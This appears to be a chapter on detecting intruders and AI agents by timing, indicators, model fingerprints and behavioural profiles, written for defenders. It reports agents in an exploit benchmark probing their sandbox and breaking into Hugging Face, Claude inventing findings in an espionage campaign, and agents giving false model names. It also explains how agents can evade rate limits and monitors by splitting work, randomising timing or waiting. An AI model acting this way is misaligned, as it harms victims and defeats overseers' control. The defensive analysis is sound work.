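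Two-thirds of these actions fell on a weekend, against 2.5% of APT1's logins. An analyst can't infer from the peak where anyone lives. The agents got into Hugging Face's workers on the Saturday, and Wijk and colleagues found that additional sets of agents had started on 10 and 11 July. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, although they had started at different times, and the investigators don't know why. The timing of agents' work depends heavily on when runs start and end. If an attacker's staff launch runs by hand, the start times may partly reflect their office hours, but much less clearly than the 1,905 logins reflected the hours of APT1's operators, who stopped for lunch.

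Activity around the clock doesn't prove that an attacker is a machine, because people can work in shifts. FireEye judged that APT30, a group that had spied on organisations since at least 2005, most likely did.

### Impossible travel

An impossible-travel rule raises an alert if an account's owner would have had to travel faster than an airliner to get between the apparent locations of two successive logins. For example, a login from London at 9 a.m. and another two hours later from Singapore, about 10,900 km away, imply a speed of more than 5,000 km/h. The rule works because a thief usually connects from a different place than the owner. A familiar cause of false alarms is a virtual private network (VPN), which can make an employee in London appear to be in Amsterdam.

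An agent's apparent location is the data centre from which its traffic leaves. Several instances of a legitimate agent can share an account and appear in three countries within a minute, so the speed calculation is no longer useful on such accounts. Attackers' agents can spread their traffic much more widely. The cloud security company Sysdig (2026) observed an intrusion on 10 May in which an AI agent took over after the attacker had broken in. The agent sent 12 requests to a cloud provider from 11 network addresses in 22 seconds, so a rule that counted requests per address would have counted at most two from any address.

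A better rule for agents is to list the permitted addresses and treat any other as suspicious. Organisations can do this because they decide where their own agents run, but it would be impractical for staff who take laptops on holiday. The rule would catch many stolen credentials, but not a misaligned agent, which is already working from a permitted address.

The impossible-travel rule still works for people's accounts, but software agents that share those accounts can set it off. If an accountant lets an agent in a distant data centre use her account while she works in the office, their logins will trigger the rule every day.

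### Long sessions and short pauses

People log out when they go home or to bed, so a login session that runs for thirty hours suggests that software, or more than one person, is using the account. The software may be an honest agent, which may work for as long as its task takes. A hostile agent's sessions can also be short. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in the intrusion Sysdig observed, the attacker used eight short sessions on a gateway server and copied an entire internal database in under two minutes.

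Long sessions may still be informative for a different reason. People make more mistakes and take more shortcuts when they are tired. Agents don't tire, but OpenAI found that the longer it let its models work on ExploitGym, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the unsanctioned message board. Many were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

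(0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 47

A monitor could compare a session's length with the time the same task usually takes, rather than with the working day, and look more closely at runs that go on far longer without a result. It isn't clear how well this would work outside hacking tests, because one of the models involved had been trained to be unusually persistent, and many honest agents also get stuck.

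The pauses between commands are a finer measure. People read the output of one command before typing the next, which leaves irregular gaps of seconds or minutes, while a script runs its commands in a fixed order with hardly any gap. APT1's operators usually typed their commands, but Mandiant also found a script of theirs that ran sixteen commands in a row to survey a network. A monitor could use the gaps to tell an intruder at a keyboard from an automated tool. The intruder was generally the greater worry because he could adapt to what he found. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike, another security company, counted only hands-on-keyboard intrusions in its annual hunting report until the 2026 edition, which added automated attacks.

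An agent can adapt its actions without pausing to type. Sysdig says the agent it observed chose its actions as it went instead of following a prepared sequence. Gaps between actions that are too short for typing are still strong evidence that software is using a person's account. They don't help detect a misbehaving agent on an agent's account, because an honest agent leaves such gaps too.

Monitors also look for activity that is too regularly timed to be human. OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Timing that regular is worth investigating on any machine where legitimate software doesn't produce it, whether a person or an agent set it up. It is easy to hide, since adding a random delay takes one line of code.

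### Response targets

Security teams have long set deadlines for responding to intrusions. One well-known target, which Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls the former industry standard, allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. Because one machine is much easier to clean than a network, whether a deadline is short enough depends on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another.

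CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. A team that took the full hour allowed for the repair could finish well after the average intruder had reached a second machine. The average can include only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and that spread to a second machine, so it leaves out those that defenders stopped on the first.

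Dwell time is the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, and Mandiant attributes most of the overall rise to those two groups. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate, so they exclude intruders who remain hidden.

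The table below lists some measured speeds for people and agents. The intervals cover different parts of an attack, so the table can't be used as a ranking.

| Interval | Attacker | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off from one criminal group to another, median | Criminal groups in 2025 (Kutscher) | 22 seconds |
| First machine to second, average | Criminals in 2025 (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes |
| Break-in to copied database | Attacker with an AI agent, May 2026 (Sysdig) | Under 1 hour |
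| Code on one worker to administrator access across several clusters | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Under 13 hours |
| Time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 (Hugging Face) | About 2½ days |
| Start of intrusion to detection, median | All intruders in 2025 (Kutscher) | 14 days |

Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that people are slow and machines are fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a criminal group, Snarky Spider, that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, in a campaign that relied on deceptive phone calls. The 22-second hand-off reflects a change in how criminal groups work together. In 2022 the group that broke in took a median of more than eight hours to pass its access to the group that would exploit it. Now the first group often installs the second group's software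 during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved this division of labour. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Response-time targets based on the pace of human attackers were already failing against well-prepared human criminals. Agents make the same preparation available to more attackers, and where a script would stop, an agent can improvise without slowing down. The targets need new thresholds. OpenAI now gives its staff half an hour to show that a severe alert is false, which is no shorter than the average criminal breakout time. Software can isolate a machine within seconds, but the organisation has to accept that the software will sometimes isolate one that is being used legitimately.

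### Spreading the work over many sessions

skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's description of thousands of small decisions "executed at machine speed across short-lived sandbox environments". The daily counts are less impressive than that phrase suggests, with recovered actions averaging one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. No single person could keep that up for 24 hours, but a dozen people working in shifts probably could. The average hides bursts and excludes actions that Hugging Face could not recover. However, Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed.

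The number of agents was more unusual. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 took part in the attack. That works out to roughly 25 recovered actions per agent over the whole period, although the counts of agents and actions come from different records and don't match exactly.

Dividing the work like this defeats a common kind of rule, which limits how fast each session can act. Suppose a monitor flags any session with more than 60 actions an hour. On Saturday 11 July, a single session performing all 320 actions an hour would have run at more than five times the limit. Six sessions sharing the work would each have performed about 53 an hour and stayed under it. Seven hundred sessions would each have acted about once every two hours, and a limit low enough to catch them would also flag almost every legitimate session.

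Defenders can respond by pooling, which means adding up activity across sessions that have something in common. Suppose that honest sessions vary in activity with a standard deviation of σ, and that each hostile session adds 0.2σ, far too little to notice. In a pool of m sessions, of which n are hostile, the extra activity is 0.2nσ. If the sessions vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is σ√m. The excess in standard deviations is then

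z = 0.2n ÷ √m

A single hostile session has a z of 0.2. A pool of 400 sessions, all hostile, has a z of 4, a level that chance would produce about three times in 100,000. If the same 400 sessions are in a pool of 40,000, z falls to 0.4, which is too low to distinguish from chance. The hard part is choosing a pool that includes the hostile sessions without too many honest ones.

Counting requests by credential often works well. The attacker in Sysdig's case used 11 addresses but had extracted only two cloud credentials, so a monitor that counts by credential can group the 12 requests. This works badly where honest and hostile agents share a credential, as many did at OpenAI. Agents can also make new credentials. At Hugging Face, according to noze, they found a signing key and used it to produce short-lived access tokens. Only a count for the underlying account or key would have kept growing,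 because a count for each token would have restarted with every new one.

Destinations can be just as hard to track. The agents controlled their software through more than a hundred single-use addresses at one public web service, so a monitor that counted connections by full address would have found no repeats. Counting by service could have revealed the traffic, provided that Hugging Face's legitimate traffic rarely went there.

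Pooling by task would have suited OpenAI's situation, with each exercise as its own pool. Pooling the whole test would have mixed the 1,200 or so agents on the message board with tens of thousands of others. The board's users were mostly discussing the exercises that nobody could solve, so pooling by exercise would have separated them better.

Pooled counts need their own thresholds, and legitimate sessions aren't fully independent. If a software update makes every agent download the same package on the same morning, the pooled count jumps even though there is no attack. Banks face a similar problem when they count purchases across cards and shops. The limit on each session is still worth keeping to catch careless attackers. CrowdStrike describes one who stole access to a paid AI model and generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

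### Agents that wait

A lone attacker can avoid rate limits by working slowly. When attackers were people, slowness was also a clue to who they were, because somebody had to pay for months of their attention. The 122-day median for espionage is consistent with this.

Waiting has long been easy for software. APT1's malware, for example, had a command that made it sleep for a set time. But a person still had to come back to continue the intrusion. In one case, an intruder returned once a week for four weeks to collect the previous week's email. The software around an agent can restart it after a month with its notes intact, and keeping it idle costs almost nothing. A slow intrusion is therefore no longer good evidence of much effort or a well-funded organisation.

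Waiting is still risky for the attacker because passwords may change, administrators may fix the flaw, or the operator may shut the run down. Adding instances can shorten the wait without making any one of them busier. At ten actions a day each, one instance would need almost five years to perform the 17,600 actions recovered at Hugging Face, while a hundred instances splitting the work would need 18 days.

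None of the agents in the July disclosures seems to have behaved like this, and OpenAI's agent overloaded a server. That is weak reassurance, because monitors are least likely to find the patient agents. Kutscher gives a human precedent in which intruders using the Brickstorm malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so no method of pooling could count the earlier events in such an intrusion once their logs had been deleted.

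### Does speed give agents away?

Defenders can find agents by looking for activity too fast to be human, but once honest staff use agents too, speed alone doesn't show which agents are hostile.

In the first quarter of 2026, AI agents set off CrowdStrike's detection leads, the raw signs that its analysts and software follow up, at 2.5 times the rate of people, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026). CrowdStrike says this makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected AI behaviour. CyberScoop reports that in the year to June the company handled an average of 14 million leads a day and sent customers about 36,000 alerts in total, or one for roughly every 140,000 leads. These figures don't separate the alerts caused by agents from those caused by people, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for speed. However, they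 suggest that agents set off many leads while doing nothing wrong.

On an agent's account, speed alone has a ratio close to 1, so it can't separate hostile sessions from honest ones. On a person's account, it remains useful as long as people do their own typing. Suppose that 80% of hostile sessions on employees' accounts run at machine speed, because some attackers slow their agents down, and that 1% of honest sessions do. The ratio of hostile to honest rates is then 80. If employees let agents use their accounts in 40% of honest sessions, the ratio falls to about 2. A company that gives agents separate accounts can keep the ratio at 80 on its employees' accounts, but it will need another signal for the agents' accounts.

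## Mistakes and reused tools

Intruders make mistakes, such as forgetting to delete a log or misconfiguring a program, and they save work by reusing tools, such as last year's attack server if it still runs. Honest users seldom leave the same traces, so these traces have high likelihood ratios as evidence of an intrusion. If the same trace turns up at two victims, the same people may have attacked both.

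A small mistake or a habit can be enough to reveal an attacker. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco describes attack software whose User-Agent, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website, is off by one space or semicolon. Slides by Bianco (2014) give the example of an attacker who packs stolen data into encrypted files of exactly 650,000 bytes. Nothing forces an attacker to choose that size, so such files are good evidence of that attacker's activity.

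AI removes some of these slips. Poor grammar used to give away many phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that language models can largely erase such clues. In an invented example, 30% of phishing emails and 10% of honest ones once contained a language mistake, so mistakes were three times as common in phishing emails. If attackers have a model polish their emails and only 5% still contain a mistake, mistakes become half as common in phishing emails as in honest ones. A mistake is then evidence that an email is honest, and a filter that penalises bad grammar mostly catches emails from honest colleagues.

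Attackers who use AI can also make new kinds of mistakes. An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. The disclosure helped Google disrupt the campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Another attacker accidentally exposed an agent's session logs and configuration files. Investigators could tell from these which model the attacker used and in which harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions), according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). Forgotten logs are still useful evidence when the attacker uses an agent, and investigators may learn more from an agent's logs than from a person's.

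### The pyramid of pain

Bianco wrote his post after Mandiant published its report on APT1. Defenders were searching their networks for the domain names in the report and paying much less attention to its data on more than 40 of the group's tools. Bianco thought this was the wrong priority, because a group can easily replace a domain name. Blocking an indicator (a trace that identifies an attack) only hurts attackers if they have trouble replacing it, so his pyramid ranks indicators by how hard they are to replace.

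The hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is at the bottom. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is excellent evidence, but changing a single bit gives the file a completely different hash. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker carries out each step, are at the top. The last column of the table is a judgement based partly on the cases below.

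| Indicator | What a human attacker must do to replace it | What changes with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change one bit | Almost nothing, since this was already free |
| IP address | Switch to another, with very little effort | Almost nothing |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, then wait up to a day or two | An agent can do the paperwork, but the wait remains |
| Network and host artefacts, such as an odd User-Agent | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it | A model can do the fixing, and some of the diagnosis |
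| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | Writing and learning take far less time |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new behaviour | The attacker can change the model or its instructions, but the target still dictates some steps |

How often the attacker replaces an indicator also matters. Suppose defenders need D hours to find an indicator and share it, and the attacker replaces it every T hours. The indicator then works for this share of the time:

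1 − D ÷ T, or zero if D is at least as large as T

If D is 24 hours, an indicator that lasts 30 days works about 97% of the time, and one that lasts an hour never works.

### Malware that writes its own code

One version of PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in 2025, prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was already using another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model to write the Windows commands for collecting documents, so the program itself did not contain them. HONESTCUE, described in the February edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group report, obtained source code from Gemini, then compiled and ran it in memory, leaving no file of that code on disk to hash.

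These programs still have fixed parts. Every new version of PROMPTFLUX had to contain the key for its Gemini account and the instructions for rewriting itself. Defenders could search for the key to find versions with different hashes, and Google could close the account. But attackers can make even these parts replaceable. The operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, can send it new Gemini keys and a new server address while it runs, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

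When malware calls a language model, the call leaves a trace in network traffic. That trace is strong evidence of trouble on a payment server that has no reason to contact a language model, but it means very little on a programmer's laptop. PROMPTSTEAL also posed as an image generator, which would have a good reason to contact an AI service.

AI-written code often has recognisable marks. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals had used a model to develop one attack script partly because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw it targeted. Such marks are weak evidence that code is hostile, because honest programmers use models too. LONGSTREAM, a program used against Ukrainian organisations, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently as harmless-looking filler. This is stronger evidence of hostility, because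 few honest programs would do it, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Higher up the pyramid, attackers used to need research, development and practice to adopt a new tool. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from 2026 in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials, in under six hours. Many defenders would probably need longer than that to analyse one new tool and distribute a rule for it.

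Other attackers use existing tools instead of building their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using ARTEX and similar ready-made frameworks for agents that test or attack networks. ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remain in use. Finding ARTEX on a network where nobody has authorised a test is still good evidence of an attack, but a reused tool like this loses much of its value for identifying the attacker.

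Techniques are at the top of the pyramid because attackers find it hard to change their behaviour. Bianco called techniques "the expression of the attacker's training" and thought retraining was probably the hardest thing to ask of an attacker. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on the same principle, that detecting an attacker higher up the pyramid forces more work on them. An attacker using agents can switch to a differently trained model by editing a configuration file, so changing behaviour may take much less effort than it did for people.

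Still, the target limits what the attacker can change. An intruder who wants a protected database must get past its access controls and read the data. A rule that detects a stolen credential moving from machine to machine works regardless of whose code is moving it. Such rules apply to AI agents too, and they matter more than before because the lower levels of the pyramid have become less useful.

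### Invented findings and failed logins

Agents make mistakes of their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

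Anthropic estimates from request volumes and activity patterns that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time in both cases was roughly 1% to 14%, which left few opportunities for the operator to make a mistake. Some attackers have since dropped the approvals. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports on a framework that exploited already-patched flaws without human input.

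Claude frequently overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle had shrunk by July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face even though most of their recovered actions failed. Agents that can retry with little effort can succeed despite frequent errors.

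Anthropic could read Claude's false claims in its own records, but a victim sees only what the agent then tries. Anthropic doesn't say how many failed logins the campaign caused. There were probably many, because Claude systematically tested stolen credentials against databases, internal services and logging systems, and even a genuine password fails on systems its owner can't access.

Repeated failures remain a strong signal on a person's account but are a weaker one on an agent's, because honest agents also guess and retry. Suppose an honest agent with an expired password fails 50 times at one service, while a hostile agent tries a stolen password once at each of 50 services and fails at 48. Counting failures gives similar totals for the two agents, but counting the services that refused the login gives 1 for the honest agent and 48 for the hostile one. Failed attempts by agents therefore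 need new thresholds, which should cover the variety of the attempts as well as their number.

A login attempt with a username or password that has never existed deserves separate attention, because an honest agent normally gets its credentials from its operator and has little reason to invent any. Such an attempt can also be innocent, for example when a harness hides part of a password before the model sees it. The model may then try to log in with the shortened version, which looks like an invented credential to the service.

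### Identifying the model and the harness

Pasquini and colleagues used that shortened password as one of several clues for identifying the software behind an attack. They built decoy services that agents would want to break into and recorded only what reached the decoys. A defender in that position can't see the agent's instructions or reasoning and can't question it directly.

The researchers tested 15 models. Fourteen ran in three general-purpose harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode), and Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. Each run used one of seven tasks, such as stealing credentials or getting in unnoticed, worded in one of five ways. The main experiments used six attacks for each pairing of model and harness.

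A useful decoy makes a request that different agents answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues define the discriminative power of a request, δ, as the average total variation distance between the answers of two model-and-harness combinations. It is 0 if all combinations give the same answers with the same frequencies, and 1 if their answers never overlap. They couldn't calculate δ directly, so they had one AI agent repeatedly redesign the decoys while another judged how well it could tell the resulting attacks apart.

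The simplest clue is the model's name. Some decoys refuse a connection until the client states which model it runs on, in a field that looks like part of the protocol. Agents gave a name in 95% of runs, but in 32% they gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. One agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 41 names. The researchers compiled a list of common false names, and their software takes the first plausible name that isn't on it. This method identifies the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

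The other clue is writing style. Before releasing its supposed secrets, a decoy demands short texts such as a log entry or a risk assessment. Software counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and averages the results into a fingerprint f. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, the average fingerprint of its earlier attacks. With μ as the average over all the stored attacks, the software picks the model that maximises

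cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

This cosine is close to 1 when the new text differs from the average in the same way as the model's earlier texts. The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified the right model on the two decoys that collected text.

| Method | Decoy tool server | Decoy change-approval desk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 88% | 90% |
| Style, with familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
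| Style, with an unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Style, with an unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Both methods combined | 90–91% | 92% |

Style is informative, since random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time. But the combined method uses style only when an agent gives no valid name, and style adds two or three percentage points to its accuracy. Most of that accuracy comes from agents identifying themselves, which an attacker can tell them not to do.

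Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models, instructing each to give a false name. The agents complied in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Using style alone, the classifier identified 77% of the agents, down from 81% without the instruction. These figures are higher than those in the table, perhaps because the classifier had been trained on all the models, harnesses and tasks, and the test used only one task.

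One proposed defence is to trust a stated name only if the database has a template for that model. This raises accuracy against lying agents to 79%, but all three false names in the test belonged to models without a template. An attacker could get past the defence by choosing the name of a model that has a template.

Identifying the harness depends less on what the agent says. When a decoy leaks passwords in several formats, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each shorten some of them in a different way, while OpenCode and Claude Code leave them whole. The decoy also holds a request open for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive at once or one after another. These clues identified the right harness in 92% of runs. The test covered only four harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so some of the clues for that harness may come from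 the model.

It is less clear how well these methods identify unfamiliar models. The researchers held back some harnesses and tasks from the classifier's training data, but no models. Matching to the closest template always returns a known model, so it misidentifies an unknown one. This problem doesn't arise when an agent states its model's name. In a small trial on the internet, a decoy recorded an attack identified as coming from DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the experiments, and nobody has independently confirmed the identification.

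Identifying agents by their writing style works best where a decoy can require a paragraph of prose, which ordinary servers don't do. Commands may be an alternative. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier system, Trace, that identified the model family from shell commands in 98% of sessions, though it chose among only seven models in a single scenario. A fingerprint identifies only the software, which honest customers may also be running. Every agent in the main experiments was an attacker, so the results give no false-positive rate for honest agents.

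Defenders can also make revealing mistakes. In 20 of 60 runs in a side experiment, agents looked up the name of the decoy's machine and found that it contained the word "trap".

### From the model to the group

Recognising the model used in an attack does little to identify the people behind it. Suppose one group always uses a particular model, and so do 40% of other attackers. Seeing that model multiplies the odds that this group is responsible by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If the group instead always used a private tool that only 1% of other attackers had, finding the tool would multiply the odds by 100. Investigators who rely on fingerprints may also mistake two groups with the same model and harness for one, or a group that switches models for two.

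A model fingerprint would not distinguish between attackers who use the same model. Anthropic gives groups labels such as GTG-1002, and Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 such labels under a later Anthropic report on misuse. If these groups all used Claude, recognising Claude would not help a victim tell them apart. Anthropic can tell them apart because it sees accounts and prompts, which a victim doesn't. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider has those records either.

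Investigators can still learn about people from their choices. The program HONESTCUE got its code from a model, but its developer still tested it in a recognisably human way. Its many versions changed in small steps, and a single account had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group therefore suspected that a single person or small group was developing it.

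Ordinary traces can still reveal a lot. One clue linking the July attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI was the name of OpenAI's package server. A server name is near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid and would have been easy to change, but the agents didn't change it.

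## Behavioural profiles and the identity behind an account

A thief who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary tools may leave no telltale file or server name, but may still work differently from the account's owner. An accountant opens much the same programs and folders every day, and someone else using her account would probably open different ones. Security firms call the search for such differences user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). An entity is anything other than a person that acts on a network, such as a server or an application.

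### Building and scoring a profile

Sentinel, Microsoft's product for analysing security logs, is a typical example. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, it compares each action with the user's history, the user's peers and the whole organisation.

The software reads logs of sign-ins, permission changes, cloud operations and programs started on Windows machines. It reduces each event to features, such as the application, device, country and resource accessed, and compares each feature with past activity over a window that Microsoft lists as 5 to 180 days, depending on the feature. An application counts as new if the user hasn't opened it for 180 days, and a country if the user hasn't connected from it for 90. Whether an action is uncommon for the user depends on only the last 10 days. Short windows adapt quickly to new habits,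 but even the longest one doesn't reach back to the last time an employee did a yearly task.

Sentinel identifies a user's peers from shared security groups and mailing lists, and keeps the 20 closest matches. Small groups count for more. In the usual form of this calculation, a group with n members in an organisation of N people is weighted ln(N ÷ n). In a company of 10,000, sharing the all-staff mailing list adds nothing, while sharing a ten-person team's list adds about 6.9. Peer comparison prevents many false alarms, for example when a whole department starts using a new program.

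Sentinel gives each activity an anomaly score from 0 to 10. Products calculate such scores in different ways, but the simplest measure of deviation is the number of standard deviations between today's value x and the user's average μ:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose an accountant reaches 5 servers on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and moves 200 MB of data, with a standard deviation of 50 MB. If her account reaches 17 servers and moves 300 MB one day, the z-scores are 8 for servers and 2 for data. The number of servers would attract attention, even though the amount of data alone hardly would.

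### Telling one user from another

In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested how well profiles can detect a masquerader, someone who uses another person's account. They recorded the first 15,000 commands of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people control largely by typing commands. Fifty users were the targets, and the other 20 supplied the masqueraders' commands.

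The researchers divided the commands into blocks of 100. They used each target's first 50 blocks to train the profile. In the next 100 blocks, a masquerader had a 1% chance of appearing at each new block and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for another. This produced 40 masquerades, which made up 4.74% of the test data. The people who built the detectors didn't know how many masquerades there were or where they occurred.

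One of the six detectors, called Uniqueness, looked for commands that were new to the account and rare among other users. Its score for a block of n commands was

score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ Wₖ × (1 − Uₖ ÷ U) × nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of times command k appears in the block, Uₖ is the number of users who had used it before, and U is the total number of users, which is 50. The weight Wₖ is 1 for a command that is new to the account and negative for a familiar one. Suppose 30 of the 100 commands are new to the account, ten other users have used each of them, and everybody uses the remaining 70. The score is 0.3 × (1 − 10 ÷ 50) = 0.24, just above the alarm threshold of 0.2319.

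The table gives the results for all six detectors. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the two error rates.

| Detector | What it examines | False alarms | Missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | New and rare commands | 1.4% | 60.6% | 28 |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Patterns over the last ten commands | 3.2% | 50.7% | 15 |
| IPAM | Whether the next command is among four predicted ones | 2.7% | 58.9% | 15 |
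| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% | 10 |
| Sequence-Match | Similarity to earlier runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% | 10 |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% | 7 |

The designers of four of the detectors aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%, but none achieved it. False alarms often came in long runs, perhaps because an honest user had started a new project. Masqueraders are rare in most organisations, so ratios of 7 to 28 would overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Schonlau and colleagues concluded that none of these detectors could work alone.

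*Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* criticises much earlier research on masqueraders, people who use someone else's account, for using honest people's ordinary work in place of real attacks. Those experiments measured whether a detector could tell one person from another, not whether it could recognise an attack. The paper's own detector modelled how users search for files and programs, and it caught every masquerader with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. This probably worked because a masquerader doesn't know where the account's owner keeps things and has to search for them. But an honest AI agent often doesn't know either, because it may start each task with no memory of the last one. Heavy searching is therefore much weaker evidence of a masquerader on an agent's account than on a person's.

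### Who is using the account?

A profile of this kind relies on one person using the account, on that person's habits staying fairly stable, and on the habits changing if someone else takes over. The Unix experiment was designed to meet these conditions, but they often fail when agents are involved.

Agents on employees' computers commonly work through the employees' own accounts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that such agents have their user's privileges, so the log records their actions under the user's name. The account's profile then combines the user's behaviour with the agent's. Suppose an accountant opens an average of 40 files per session, with a standard deviation of 20, and her agent opens an average of 4,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A thief who uses her account to open 1,000 files is 48 standard deviations above her own average. If half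 of the account's sessions are the agent's, the combined average is 2,020 and the standard deviation is about 2,100, which puts the thief about half a standard deviation below average.

A better detector could distinguish two kinds of session and flag the thief's because it fits neither. It would not help if the thief gave the accountant's agent a new task.

Even a record of consent may not show that a person gave it. Canale and Soulis built a detector that shows employees a notice about unapproved AI tools and logs an event when they accept it. Canale and Soulis warn that the event proves only that code ran under the employee's identity, since any program running as that employee could have logged it.

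Agents also share accounts with one another, as OpenAI's did when many of them used the same credentials for the company's package server. A profile of that account would describe the agents' combined behaviour, so one agent could change its behaviour completely without changing the average much.

Giving every instance its own account creates the opposite problem of having hardly any history to compare with. Sentinel treats an account as new for 30 days, but an instance may finish its work in minutes. A monitor can instead build a profile of the role, such as "agent that answers customers' emails", and compare each instance with others in the same role. Schonlau and colleagues note that unusual behaviour is easier to spot in a homogeneous group of users, and few groups are as homogeneous as copies of one model doing the same job. But copies may share a fault, and if all of them leak customers'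 addresses, none looks unusual.

### Changes of prompt, model and purpose

Human habits also change over time. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for security, says that analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the profiles as each user's normal behaviour shifts. But an accountant who moves to a new project keeps many of her old habits, whereas an operator can change almost everything an agent does by rewriting its prompt or giving it a different task.

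A model update can change every agent's behaviour at once. Suppose an update causes 500 agents to start using a tool that none of them has used before. A rule that flags first use raises 500 alerts. A rule that also requires the action to be uncommon among peers raises none, because all the peers have changed too. If an attacker has subverted one of the 500 and is using the same tool to steal data, the first rule raises 499 false alarms alongside the real one, and the second misses the theft.

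Updating the profiles automatically is only a partial remedy. The Compression detector in the Unix experiment learned only from data that hadn't raised an alarm, so its thresholds sank until normal variation began to look like an intrusion. Operators of agents can do better by running the old and new versions on the same tasks before the switch and recording how their behaviour differs, which employers can't do with a person.

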